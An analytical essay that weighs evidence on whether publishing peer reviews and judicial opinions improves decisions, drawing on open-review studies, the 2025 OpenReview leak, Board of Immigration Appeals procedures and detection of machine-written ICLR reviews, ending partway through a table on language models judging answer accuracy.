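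The five extra sentences in open reports are a modest difference, because length varies much more than that within each group. The middle half of open reports ran from 12 to 37 sentences, and that of unpublished reports from 10 to 28. Open reports also had a higher "information score" (0.52 against 0.46), but the score depends on how many sentences of each type a report contains, so it partly measures length. Goldberg and colleagues' padding experiment showed how easily length can be mistaken for quality.

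Differences between publishers are an obvious alternative explanation. According to the study's acknowledgments, Springer Nature supplied the open reports, and Elsevier supplied the other part of the data. If the open and unpublished reports divide mostly along those lines, any difference in the publishers' review forms, instructions or invited reviewers would look like an effect of openness. The study's models of the information score adjusted for journal ranking and for reviewers' gender, seniority and region, but no adjustment could separate the effect of openness from that of the publisher if the two always occur together.

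The acknowledgments in Álvarez-García and colleagues' study thank reviewers for "signing or allowing their review reports to be published", so some of the open reports may have carried names. If so, the study doesn't separate the effect of publishing reports from the effect of naming reviewers. Journals also usually publish reports only for papers they accept. A reviewer who wants a paper accepted after changes has a reason to list the changes, while one who thinks it is hopeless may write only a few lines. If the unpublished reports include those on rejected papers, they would be shorter and contain fewer suggestions even if the publication policy had no effect on reviewers. Álvarez-García and colleagues had no access to the manuscripts and say they could not assess the papers' initial quality.

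### Fewer retractions at PLOS

The Public Library of Science (PLOS), a non-profit publisher, lets authors decide whether to publish the reviews of their articles. *Who chooses open peer review* (Barnett and Spick, 2026) compared PLOS articles with and without published reviews. The version that Ewe (2026) summarizes covers 116,359 articles, about 40% of which have published reviews. PLOS reports a similar share in Morton's *Looking back on four years of Published Peer Review at PLOS*, with more than 30,000 published review histories out of about 74,000 eligible articles.

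At any given time, a journal was about a quarter less likely to retract an article with open reviews than a similar one without them (hazard ratio 0.75, interval 0.60 to 0.93). Articles with open reviews also collected 7% more citations.

Better reviewing is an unlikely explanation. According to PLOS's *Open peer review*, authors choose whether to publish the reviews after a journal has accepted their article, when the reviewers have already finished. The reviewers of both groups faced the same possibility of publication while writing, so the authors' later choice can't have changed what they wrote. Publishing the reports could still have an effect afterwards, but if readers use them to find errors, open articles should have more retractions.

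Barnett and Spick's explanation is that authors confident in their work are more willing to show the reviews. Authors in the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands and Ethiopia chose to publish reviews more often, and authors in Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Pakistan, Poland and China less often. Ewe adds that authors with European Research Council funding were also more likely to publish them, and that the pattern doesn't seem to come from authors publishing only favorable reviews.

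An invented example shows that confidence alone could produce the whole difference. A publisher accepts 80,000 careful papers and 20,000 careless ones. Authors publish the reviews for 45% of the careful papers and 20% of the careless ones. The publisher eventually retracts 0.4% of careful papers and 1.4% of careless ones, and publishing the reviews has no effect on either rate.

| | Reviews published | Reviews unpublished |
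|---|---|---|
| Careful papers | 36,000 | 44,000 |
| Careless papers | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Retractions of careful papers | 144 | 176 |
| Retractions of careless papers | 56 | 224 |
| Retraction rate | 200 of 40,000 (0.50%) | 400 of 60,000 (0.67%) |

Papers with published reviews have a 25% lower retraction rate, the same ratio as at PLOS, although publishing the reviews had no effect. Barnett and Spick adjusted their estimate for other characteristics of the articles, but they could not adjust for how careful the authors were, because no database records that.

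The choice to publish reviews is still useful to readers. In the example, 10% of papers with published reviews are careless, compared with 27% of the others, so a reader who knows nothing else should trust the open ones slightly more. Readers lose this information if the publisher makes publishing reviews compulsory. The retraction rate among papers with published reviews would then rise from 0.50% to 0.60%, and anyone comparing the two periods might conclude that the rule had made the papers worse, even though no paper had changed.

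### Citations

The 7% difference in citations is small, and other research doesn't clearly confirm it. *Open peer review correlates with altmetrics but not with citations* (2024) used papers from *Nature Communications* and *PLoS One*. Altmetrics count online attention, such as mentions in the news and on social media. Authors who publish their reviews may also promote their papers more actively, which would raise online attention even if the reviews had no effect.

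Published reviews also let researchers study which kinds of reviewing are associated with later success. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, used a language model to analyze the peer review correspondence on 8,000 *Nature Communications* papers from 2017 to 2024. Papers whose reviewers criticized more strongly, made more substantial comments and asked for more work had more citations three years after publication. The constructiveness of the comments was almost unrelated to citations, although it is one of the seven questions in the Review Quality Instrument's overall score.

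Tough reviewing may have improved these papers, but reviewers may also criticize papers most when they make big claims, and such papers attract citations anyway. The link between criticism and citations was strongest for criticism of a paper's novelty and central concepts, which fits either explanation. All the papers had passed review, so the sample leaves out any that were rejected after harsh reviews. It also contains no unpublished reviews, so it can't show whether publishing reviews made reviewers more demanding.

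### When authors lose the choice

In 2020, *Nature* began letting authors choose whether to publish the reviews of their papers, as PLOS does and as *Nature Communications* had done since 2016. Since 16 June 2025, *Nature* has automatically linked the reports and the authors' replies to every research article published from a new submission. Reviewers remain anonymous unless they ask to be named.

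This removes the selection effect that dominates the PLOS comparison, because the rule applies to confident and nervous authors alike. A before-and-after study could show whether reviewers changed their behavior, but nobody seems to have published one for *Nature* or *Nature Communications*. *Nature* papers submitted under the new rule have had little time to collect citations or retractions, though researchers could already study the reviewers' reports.

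Such a study couldn't rely on the public record, because older reports are public only where authors agreed to publish them. The journal would have to open its archive of unpublished reports. Comparing 2024 with 2026 would also pick up every other change over those years, including the spread of machine-written reviews. In the Elsevier pilot, for example, Bravo and colleagues attributed most of the fall in reviewers' willingness to review to a wider trend.

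*Nature*'s fixed starting date allows a better design. Papers submitted in the weeks just before and after 16 June 2025 should be similar, and so should their reviewers. Researchers could compare the reports on the two groups, after checking that authors hadn't rushed to submit before that date. Even then, the comparison would show only the effect of making publication certain rather than possible for reports on accepted papers. Reviewers of earlier papers already knew that the authors might publish their reports, and *Nature* still doesn't publish reports on rejected papers.

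### Rejections that stay on the record

The survey respondents worried most about authors. When a fully open conference rejects a paper, the paper and its reviews stay online, where reviewers at the next conference can find them. Rao and colleagues cite a 2021 trial by Ivan Stelmakh and others, which found that reviewers judge a paper more harshly when they learn it is a resubmission. The trial's title refers to novice reviewers, so experienced ones may react differently.

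About 42% of respondents ranked this resubmission bias the most important of five possible effects of full openness. Some reported an extreme case, in which a new reviewer copied an old review of their paper word for word even though they had substantially revised it.

A reviewer could reply that an earlier rejection is evidence against a paper. We can estimate how strong that evidence is from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers. Each committee accepted 22.7% of the papers, and about 15% of those the other committee had rejected, so a rejection justifies only some doubt. An old rejection should count for even less when a paper is resubmitted, because authors usually revise it first, while the two NeurIPS committees judged the same version.

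Even when a committee reacts fairly to an earlier rejection, its verdict is no longer independent, so one committee's mistake makes later ones more likely. Suppose each committee would accept a decent paper with probability 0.5. If the committees judge independently, three in a row reject it 12.5% of the time (0.5³). If seeing an earlier rejection lowers the second and third committees' probability of acceptance to 0.4, all three reject it 18% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6).

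The partially open policy largely avoids this problem by letting authors keep rejected papers private, but it also hides the reviews that led to wrongful rejections from everyone except the authors and the committee. Some respondents welcomed one advantage of full openness, that it discourages authors from submitting papers they know to be weak.

### The November 2025 leak

About a third of respondents feared being identified from a published review. On 27 November 2025, less than three months after the survey closed, ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview's programming interface could reveal the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs at ICLR and other conferences. Someone had already used the bug to collect names and circulated them online. *Another vivid example*, a blog post by aritang, quotes ICLR's statement that the data covered over ten thousand of its papers, or 45% of the conference.

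The leak came while reviewers were discussing papers with the authors and could still change their scores. ICLR (2026) reports that it immediately began to hear of collusion attempts, threats and harassment, which left reviewers feeling pressured to raise or lower their scores. The bug had existed since the discussion began three weeks earlier, so the organizers restored every score to what it was before the authors replied, froze the discussion and assigned papers to new area chairs.

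The reset also erased legitimate changes of mind. At the previous year's conference, about 31% of reviewers changed at least one score during the discussion. If 2026 was similar, the reset discarded score changes that thousands of reviewers had made because an author answered their objection.

OpenReview stores reviewers' names for closed conferences too, so publishing reports did not cause the leak. Public reports probably made it more harmful, because anyone with the list could match a name to a review. According to aritang, people posted reviewers' names in comments under the reviews. The blog also describes a reviewer who had listed 40 weaknesses and 40 questions for each paper and quickly raised a score after the names leaked. This is one unverified story, but it fits the psychiatry trial, where reviewers recommended rejection less often when authors would learn their names.

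The leak's timing also mattered. *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) describes the effect on ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system for language-technology conferences, as very minor because nearly all its reviews were already final. An author who learns a reviewer's name after the decision can still retaliate, but can no longer change the score. ACL, the association behind those conferences, threatened anyone who used the leaked names with rejection and multi-year bans.

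Some researchers responded to the leak by calling for reviewing with every name visible, authors' as well as reviewers'. *Who Pays for Open Review* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how this would affect authors by comparing ICLR 2026 submissions that had a public preprint before reviewing began with those that did not, since reviewers could find the authors' names in a preprint. Ratings rose with the reputation of the authors' institutions in both groups, but rose faster where a preprint existed. Averaged over a paper's authors, the extra advantage was about 0.19 points on ICLR's 0-to-10 scale between the least and most prestigious institutions. The effect was concentrated among borderline papers, where small differences decide acceptance.

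Authors choose whether to post a preprint, so this comparison has the same weakness as the PLOS one. Well-known groups may post their strongest papers early. To hold the papers fixed, Zhao and colleagues ran a cue test in which five language models rated 600 submissions under invented descriptions of the author. Four of the models raised their ratings by 0.2 to 0.6 points when the description changed from a little-known researcher to a famous one. Human reviewers may react more or less strongly than the models, but the preprint comparison suggests that they react in the same direction.

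## Publishing judicial opinions

Journals publish reviews mainly to make reviewers more careful or to treat authors fairly. Courts also publish their opinions so that later courts can follow them and the public can see how judges use their power.

A losing party deciding whether to appeal needs a written opinion, as does a higher court checking the decision, but the court can send it to them privately. Researchers can therefore study the value of giving reasons in courts that stop writing opinions, and the value of publication in courts that start releasing opinions they used to keep private.

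In the Smriko case, the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions within the US Justice Department, upheld a deportation order without explanation, although the case raised substantial new legal questions. The Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, called this arbitrary. It sent the case back because, without an opinion, it lacked the Board's interpretation of the statute, which it wanted before ruling.

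A written opinion helps a higher court only if someone appeals. Stanford News (2015) reports a study by David Hausman, who found that immigration judges who order deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues are no more likely to be reversed. The harsher judges also decide faster, which leaves immigrants less time to find a lawyer and appeal, so many of these judges' decisions never reach the Board of Immigration Appeals.

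### Opinions that don't set precedent

US federal appeal courts mark most of their opinions "unpublished" or "nonprecedential". The courts still post these opinions online, and legal databases carry them, but later panels don't have to follow them. Lawyers may cite any issued since 2007. The panel that decides a case usually chooses the label, under local rules that reserve precedent for cases that matter beyond the parties, such as those that settle a new point of law.

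Nonprecedential opinions save judges time because they can be a few pages written for parties who already know the facts. When judges write a binding opinion, they have to consider how lawyers will use each sentence in later cases.

We can learn little about the effects of publication by comparing precedential and non-precedential opinions. If the precedential ones are longer and contain more dissents, that is probably because judges choose difficult cases as precedents. Both kinds are also public, so the comparison is about precedent rather than publication.

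The Board of Immigration Appeals designates about 30 of its roughly 30,000 decisions a year as precedent and publishes only those. According to Public Citizen's *New York Legal Assistance Group v. Board of Immigration Appeals*, the others were not available online as of 2018, and the Board kept only a small portion of them on paper at a library in Falls Church, Virginia. Government lawyers could read these decisions but immigrants' lawyers could not, according to a Jotwell review of an article by Faiza Sayed.

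### Immigration appeals without an opinion

The Board is also the best-documented case of a tribunal that stopped giving reasons. Until 1999, three members normally decided each appeal. That year, a rule allowed a single member to affirm some decisions without an opinion because, the Justice Department (1999) explained, the number of appeals had doubled in five years. In those cases, the immigration judge's opinion became the government's final decision. In March 2002 the Board extended the procedure to asylum cases.

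The Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* reports that unexplained summary rulings rose from 9% of the Board's decisions in February 2002 to 38% in March and more than half by August. Nearly all of the August summary rulings upheld the immigration judge.

A 2008 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compared asylum appeals before and after the change. Between October 1997 and mid-March 2002, the Board ruled in the applicant's favor in 21% of cases. From then until September 2006, it did so in 10% of cases and affirmed without an opinion in 44%. The table gives the figures for each fiscal year, which starts in October.

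| Fiscal year | Ruled for the applicant | Affirmed without an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 29% | 0% |
| 1999 | 19% | 0% |
| 2000 | 25% | 0% |
| 2001 | 16% | 0% |
| 2002 | 8% | 45% |
| 2003 | 11% | 55% |
| 2004 | 8% | 45% |
| 2005 | 11% | 32% |
| 2006 | 14% | 23% |

The yearly figures make it harder to attribute the whole decline to the missing opinions. Applicants' success rate had already fallen from 29% to 16% before the Board used the procedure in asylum cases. After 2003, the share of unexplained decisions fell by more than half, but the success rate rose by only three percentage points.

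The Board also decided many more cases after the change, about 63,300 in GAO's comparison, up from 21,700 in a period of about the same length before it. The two success rates imply roughly 4,600 wins before the change and 6,400 after it, so the extra 41,600 decisions added only about 1,800 wins, a rate of 4%. The backlog may have contained mostly weak appeals that the Board could now reject quickly, or the Board may have been reading files less carefully and missing good appeals. GAO could not separate these explanations because it had no data on the merits of individual cases.

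### What else changed in 2002

A critique by the American Bar Association's immigration commission lists several other changes from the same year. Single members, rather than panels of three, began deciding most cases. The Justice Department cut the Board from 23 members to 11, and the commission considers it undisputed that the members who had to leave had been more favorable to immigrants. The Board also lost its power to review the facts afresh.

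Some of these changes came too late to explain the first drop in applicants' success. The rule that contained them took effect in late September 2002, after the success rate for all appeals had fallen from one in four to one in ten, according to the commission. While the rate was falling, single members were deciding more cases and writing fewer opinions. They also knew that about half of them would lose their posts, and the commission suspects that this encouraged them to "play it safe". The data can't separate these three influences.

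Members could skip the opinion only when they upheld the immigration judge, so the procedure also made upholding a decision much faster than overturning it. Suppose a member has eight hours to decide 30 appeals, needs an hour to explain a ruling for the immigrant and can affirm without an opinion in five minutes. Six rulings for the immigrant and 24 affirmances take exactly eight hours, so the member can't rule for more than 20% of the immigrants, however many deserve to win. The commission similarly warns of an incentive to "rubber stamp" removal orders. If this incentive made the Board harsher, its experience shows the danger of requiring reasons for only one outcome, and a tribunal that dropped opinions for both outcomes might not become harsher.

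Between 2004 and 2006, three-member panels ruled for the applicant in 52% of asylum cases and single members in 7%. This gap is weak evidence about the value of having three members, because the rules sent cases to panels when a single member saw something to correct, such as a clear error of fact.

### How federal courts treated the Board's decisions

*BIA Restructuring and Streamlining Procedures* (2006), a fact sheet from the Executive Office for Immigration Review, the part of the Justice Department that runs the Board, defends the new procedure. It reports that federal courts still affirmed more than 90% of the Board's decisions, about the same share as before, and that immigrants now took about 30% of the Board's decisions to federal court, up from 5%.

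If federal courts overturned 8% of the decisions they reviewed in both periods, they overturned 0.4% of all the Board's decisions before the change (5% × 8%) and 2.4% after it (30% × 8%). The affirmance rate could therefore have stayed the same while the share of all decisions that courts overturned rose sixfold. That rise could mean the Board made more mistakes, or only that more immigrants asked a court to review their cases.

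The fact sheet suggests that quicker decisions gave immigrants a stronger incentive to go to court to delay deportation. If so, the extra appeals should have been weaker than the earlier ones and the affirmance rate should have risen, though it had little room to rise. The missing opinions don't fully explain the extra appeals either. By fiscal year 2005, fewer than 20% of the Board's decisions lacked an opinion, yet immigrants continued to file more petitions.

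The affirmance rate may also be an unreliable measure, because courts with many more cases may examine each one less closely. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang 2011) uses the surge in cases as a natural experiment to test whether appeal courts became more deferential. Federal courts also never review the Board's mistakes in the immigrant's favor, because the government can't appeal the Board's decisions to them.

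Affirming without an opinion also makes it harder to know what the Board thought. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the current rules in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026). A member who affirms without an opinion must find that the immigration judge reached the correct result and that any errors were harmless, but doesn't have to agree with the judge's reasons. The federal court then reviews the judge's opinion, which may not contain the Board's grounds for upholding the result. The American Bar Association's commission wanted to allow the procedure only where the Board also agreed with the judge's reasoning.

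In February 2026 the Justice Department went further and issued a rule making the Board's review of the merits discretionary. The Board would have dismissed every appeal unless a majority of its members voted within ten days to hear it. The court struck down much of the rule the day before it was due to take effect, because the department had not first invited public comment. *New BIA Procedural Rules* (Sury, 2026) lists several of the rule's provisions as still not in effect in June.

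The pressure behind such rules has grown. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, immigrants and the government filed nearly 100,000 appeals in the year to September 2025, and the Board has 15 members. If a single member decided each appeal, each member would have to decide about 27 every working day.

### Bail in Kentucky and online judgments in China

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult a score of how risky it was to release a defendant before trial. If the score was low or moderate, the default was to release the defendant without requiring money first, and a judge who departed from it had to give a reason. If having to give reasons makes judges check their intuitions, they should have departed from the default only when they had good grounds.

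Megan Stevenson's study of the law found only a small rise in releases, and judges drifted back towards their old habits over time. Alex Albright found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, so requiring a reason didn't remove unequal treatment. But the law introduced the default, the compulsory score and the explanation together, so comparing outcomes before and after it doesn't show what effect the explanation had. The explanation might have prevented even more departures from the default, or it might have become a formality.

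China made a larger change to publication in 2014, when the Supreme People's Court began requiring courts to post most of their judgments on a national website. The site now holds well over 100 million documents. Chinese courts were already writing judgments, so the policy changed who could read them but not whether judges gave reasons. This makes it a better test of publication than the Board's 2002 reform.

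The evidence from China still has two weaknesses. The country reformed the selection and accountability of its judges in the same years, so any improvement after 2014 could have come from those reforms. Courts have also posted judgments unevenly, and far fewer in recent years. A court that leaves out its embarrassing judgments will look better online even if its judges decide cases as they did before. To avoid this problem, a researcher would need the courts' internal records, including the judgments they didn't post.

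### Do reasons make people accept a ruling?

Courts also give reasons to persuade the losing side and the public that a ruling is legitimate. A ruling can become more acceptable without becoming more accurate, so experiments that ask readers what they think of a ruling don't measure its quality.

Dan Simon and Nicholas Scurich (2011) asked about 700 lay people to rate three court decisions, each presented with one of four types of reasoning. They told participants to judge how the court reached its decision, regardless of whether they liked the result. Participants still gave high ratings when they agreed with the outcome and low ratings when they didn't. The type of reasoning affected the ratings of people who disagreed with the outcome but made little difference to those who agreed.

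Reasons seem to matter most to readers who dislike the result, and these are the readers a court most needs to persuade. But the experiment does not show that public approval is a sign of a well-reasoned opinion, because approval depended mostly on the verdict, which participants could have judged without reading any reasons.

The surge in immigration appeals is a rough measure of whether people accept rulings outside the laboratory, since those who accept a ruling don't usually challenge it. But immigrants facing deportation have good reason to appeal however clear the opinion is, and those who can't afford a lawyer may not appeal even a badly reasoned one.

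### The case against relying on published opinions

Judges often decide which of their opinions become precedent, and those opinions alone give a distorted picture of the court. For example, about one in a thousand of the Board's decisions becomes precedent. These decisions come from panels of three or from the whole Board and set out detailed reasoning, whereas a single member decides most of the other cases. A law student who read only these precedents would expect immigrants' cases to receive far more thorough consideration than most do.

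An opinion drafted by a clerk may also reflect little of the judge's own work, and Liu found that delegating the writing reinforced bias. At the Board, a staff attorney reviews every case before a member does. If staff attorneys wrote most of the opinions before 2002, members lost little of the benefit of writing when the opinions disappeared, but they did lose a draft that might have alerted them to a problem.

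Publication might also reward judges for the wrong skills. *Professional Irresponsibility and Judicial Opinions* (Varsava, 2021) collects the writing advice that American judges receive, much of which urges them to entertain readers, tell a story and develop a personal voice. Neil Gorsuch's lively opinions, for example, attracted admiring press coverage before he joined the Supreme Court.

Varsava argues that this advice conflicts with a judge's duties to describe the important facts accurately, represent both sides fairly and give a reasonable legal justification. Some judges include legally irrelevant details about the people in a case to make the story more engaging. Spamann and Klöhn's experiment suggests why this is risky, since a general's attitude after the war seems to have affected whether judges upheld his conviction. A judge who looks for vivid details to include may pay them more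 attention while deciding, and an appeal judge who reads the opinion will see them too.

Varsava recommends a restrained, uniform style, which courts could adopt through their own rules or legislatures could require. She points out that statute drafters are taught to use the same word whenever they mean the same thing, while judges are encouraged to vary their wording. Judge Richard Posner, who found that reasoning can look half-baked on paper, disagrees. He argues that vivid opinions hold readers' attention and bring out the considerations that matter. Readers can't easily criticize an opinion they don't finish, but an entertaining one may distract them from a weak argument. Varsava acknowledges good arguments on both sides.

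The idea that an audience makes judges more careful depends on readers rewarding care. If judges write for journalists and writing teachers, publication may make their prose livelier without improving their verdicts. But most judges have little chance of fame, and their most likely critical reader is probably a lawyer for the losing side.

### What a test of publication would need

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of publication. The Board changed almost everything else when it stopped giving reasons, the effect of Kentucky's requirement to give reasons was not tested separately, and China published its judgments during wider reforms.

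A legal settlement may provide a better test. According to LexisNexis' *NYLAG Unpub. BIA FOIA Update* (2023), the Board must now put nearly all its decisions online within six months of issuing them. It is also posting older decisions, most of them from 2017 onwards, in stages until 2028. Members writing today know that anyone can look up their work, which they had little reason to expect in 2017. Researchers will eventually be able to read decisions from both periods, including those that nobody appealed.

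They could test whether members became more consistent. Immigration judges can differ widely. GAO found that in San Francisco, among applicants who had first applied to an asylum officer, the odds of winning asylum were about 39 times as high with the most generous judge as with the strictest, after adjusting for nationality, legal representation and several other factors. If the strictest judge granted 10% of claims, the most generous would have granted about 81%. These are the two extremes among 23 judges, so chance probably widened the gap. If the Board assigns similar cases to its members, a narrower spread in their decisions after 2022 would suggest that publication made them more consistent, though changes of government and immigration policy could also affect the spread.

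A randomized trial would be more convincing. A tribunal that doesn't publish its opinions could write one for the parties in every case, randomly choose half the cases for publication, and tell each judge before work starts whether the opinion will be published. A second judge, who isn't told this, would decide the case from the same record without seeing the opinion. If the two judges disagreed on 25% of the unpublished cases, about as often as the NeurIPS committees did, the tribunal would need about 1,100 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20% among the published ones. That is a small fraction of what the Board decides in a year.

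The parties in such a trial would get the judge's reasons either way. Testing the effect of writing opinions would require a third group of cases without them, and the losing parties in that group would have no stated reasons to challenge on appeal. A court could avoid this problem by having its judges decide invented or closed cases.

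## Can readers catch bad judgments from the reasons?

Publishing reasons could be worthwhile even if it never changes how a judge behaves, because outsiders could use the reasons to find wrong verdicts. This idea, the inspection premise, holds only if the reasons are specific enough to check and the reader is able to check them.

A reviewer who writes only that the argument wasn't convincing gives readers nothing specific to check. A claim that a particular lemma is false is specific enough, but readers can check it only if they know the mathematics, have a copy of the paper and have time to read it.

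### Counting what a reader catches

Suppose a journal issues 1,000 verdicts and 100 of them are wrong. Someone reads them all along with the reasons and flags 150 as suspicious. Of these, 60 are wrong and 90 are sound, so 40% of the flags are right and the reader misses 40 errors.

We can credit the reasons with this result only if we know how the reader would have done without them. The table adds two invented comparisons in which the readers also flag 150 verdicts.

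| Reader | Wrong verdicts flagged | Sound verdicts flagged | Share of flags that are right | Wrong verdicts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the work, the verdict and the reasons | 60 | 90 | 40% | 40 |
| Has only the work and the verdict | 35 | 115 | 23% | 65 |
| Picks verdicts at random | 15 | 135 | 10% | 85 |

The reader would have found 35 errors from the work alone, so the reasons account for 25 of the 60.

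A reader catches a wrong verdict only when both conditions hold, so their rates multiply. If 75 of the 100 wrong verdicts come with reasons specific enough to expose the mistake, and the reader recognizes the mistake in 80% of those, the reader catches 60. A reader who recognized every exposed mistake would still catch only 75. The other 25 include verdicts from vague reviews and from reviews whose stated reasons are true but didn't decide the verdict.

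Someone also has to review each flagged case again before its verdict is changed. If the journal reversed all 150 flagged verdicts, it would correct 60 and spoil 90, raising the number of wrong verdicts from 100 to 130. If the second review is right 90% of the time, it leaves 6 of the 60 errors in place and spoils 9 of the 90 sound verdicts. Together with the 40 errors that were never flagged, that makes 55 wrong verdicts.

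Inspection also becomes less efficient as judges get better. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong, and the reader still flags 60% of wrong verdicts and 10% of sound ones. That makes 12 wrong verdicts and 98 sound ones, so only 11% of the flags are right.

### Citations that reviewers asked for

The example assumes that somebody reads all 1,000 sets of reasons, but published reviews get few readers. Barnett and Rodgers (2025), in *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?*, found that a random sample of 200 reviews, from four journals that publish all of them, averaged 1.2 views a year each. If careful readers reached only one review in ten, they would flag about 6 of the 100 errors.

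The same study found a problem that reading reviews one at a time would probably not have revealed. In the four journals, all published by F1000, reviewers sign their reports. The journals also publish every version of each article, so Barnett and Rodgers could see, for 37,332 reviews, whether the article cited the reviewer's own work and what the reviewer recommended. They compared only reviewers of the same version of the same article, so differences between articles couldn't distort the result.

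In revised versions, reviewers whose work the article cited were more likely to approve it than other reviewers were (60% against 48%, odds ratio 1.61, interval 1.16 to 2.23). In first versions, a citation made no significant difference. This may be because authors learn the reviewers' names only after submitting the first version.

Barnett and Rodgers then looked at 441 first-round reviews in which a reviewer the article hadn't cited mentioned their own publications. Of these reviewers, 92% approved the revised version if the authors had added a citation to them, compared with 76% if they hadn't. This comparison was unplanned and didn't match reviewers by article, and authors who added the citation may also have followed the reviewer's other advice more closely.

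Reviewers who cited other people's articles were more likely than the rest to recommend outright rejection, but reviewers who cited their own articles were not. This difference is harder to explain innocently, and Barnett and Rodgers suggest that reviewers who wanted a citation preferred to give the authors a chance to add it.

A reader of a single review usually can't tell whether a request for a citation is fair, because a good reviewer works in the same field and may have written the most relevant article. Some cases are clearer. The journals tell reviewers to explain any request to cite their own work, but some reviewers wrote only that the authors "might consider" a list of publications. One review went through even though it was public, cited six of the reviewer's own articles, and began a passage with "Certainly!", as a chatbot might.

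The journal *eLife* published the reviews of *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?*, and one of them meets both conditions. The reviewer complained that the abstract gave figures for the effect in revised versions but none for the null result in first versions. Anyone can check this by reading the abstract the reviewer saw. The final abstract gives both figures.

Public records can also weaken a suspicion, such as critics' worry that reviewers in open reviewing will copy the reviews they can see. *Does the use of open, non-anonymous peer review in scholarly publishing introduce bias?* (2019) examined the reports at F1000Research, the largest of the four journals. Reviewers who mentioned an earlier review were no more likely to reach the same judgment. However, reviewers may follow an earlier review without mentioning it.

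### Machine-written reviews at ICLR

ICLR suits this kind of work because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers too. *Science or Slop?* (2026) calls it the only venue that publishes reviews for every submission. In November 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that a language model had written some of the reviews he received. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), he asked for help on social media, and Pangram, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, then analyzed all of the conference's roughly 75,800 reviews.

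Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that Pangram's software classified 15,899 reviews as fully machine-written and more than half as involving some AI. As a check, Pangram ran the software on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it classified no fully human review as fully machine-written. This is good evidence against false alarms on purely human text, but weaker evidence about reviews that a person drafted and a model rewrote, which are harder to classify.

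Another detector gave a very different split. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared the two on reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers.

| Type of review | Pangram's detector | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully machine-written | 24% | 5% |
| Written by a person and refined by a model | 32% | 61% |
| Fully human | 44% | 34% |

Nobody can tell which column is more accurate without a record of how the reviewers worked. Both detectors classify more than half of the reviews as involving a language model, so that finding is fairly safe. The 21% figure depends on how the detector distinguishes writing from refining.

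Authors seem to be good at recognizing machine-written reviews of their papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) collected 58 ICLR 2026 reviews that authors had accused of being machine-written. Pangram's detector classified 86.2% of them as fully machine-written and 3.4% as fully human. If the detector is right, these accusations were far more accurate than the 40% in the invented example. But the 50 reviews they caught are only 0.3% of the 15,899, and most authors who noticed something presumably didn't complain in public. Some may also have run the detector before complaining, in which case its agreement is little evidence that they could recognize the reviews themselves.

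A machine-written review can contain the right verdict, so authorship is only a clue to whether the judgment is sound. Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were leaving both the writing and the judgment to the model. This pattern doesn't hold across all years and methods. *MELD* (2026), which used a different detector and adjusted for rating scales, found almost identical ratings in flagged and unflagged reviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025.

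*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* also tested whether human or machine scores better predicted ICLR's decisions. On 8,015 papers with at least one human and one machine-written review, the human scores ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 82% of the time, and the machine scores did so 71% of the time. On papers with at least two reviews of each type, the figures were 80% and 75%. The narrower gap suggests that the machine scores did worse in the first comparison partly because their averages included fewer reviews. The committee may also have ignored reviews that looked machine-written, which would favor the human scores.

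In response to the complaints, ICLR (2025) restated its rules that reviewers must disclose their use of language models and are responsible for whatever they submit. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, the conference also invited authors to report the worst reviews in confidence and warned that careless reviewers could have their own papers rejected. An outsider's suspicion about one review had led to a check of the whole conference, which was possible because of the public record. ICLR's response concerned how reviewers had worked, and the committee still had to decide whether any particular paper had received the wrong verdict.

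### How long it takes to check a review

Checking whether a criticism is correct takes longer than judging whether it sounds like a chatbot wrote it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They rated whether each one was correct, significant and supported by sufficient evidence. The work took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism and nearly six hours per paper. Reviewers in the 2010 *BMJ* trial took less than three hours, on average, to write a review.

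Emi cites the economist Alex Imas's argument that judging the quality of an AI review takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. This is roughly right for a full check, but a reader looking for wrong verdicts may not need one. If each reviewer marked the one criticism that decided the recommendation, a specialist could check it in about ten minutes, or check 1,000 verdicts in around 160 hours. This works only if reviewers know which criticism was decisive and are willing to say so, and the experiments on federal judges give reason to doubt both.

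### When the reader is a language model

Readers short of time may ask a language model to do the checking. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this kind of reader with the comparison that the invented example calls for. One model, in the position of the judge, answered a question and wrote out its reasoning. A second model, in the position of the outside reader, then decided whether the answer was right, seeing either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning.

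In one test, the small model Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 116 right and 384 wrong. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of answers.

| Reader | Wrong answers caught, without reasoning | Wrong answers caught, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without reasoning | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 193 | 55 | 18 | 5 |
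| Llama 3 70B | 161 | 98 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 267 | 274 | 13 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 211 | 294 | 10 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 274 | 355 | 11 | 51 |

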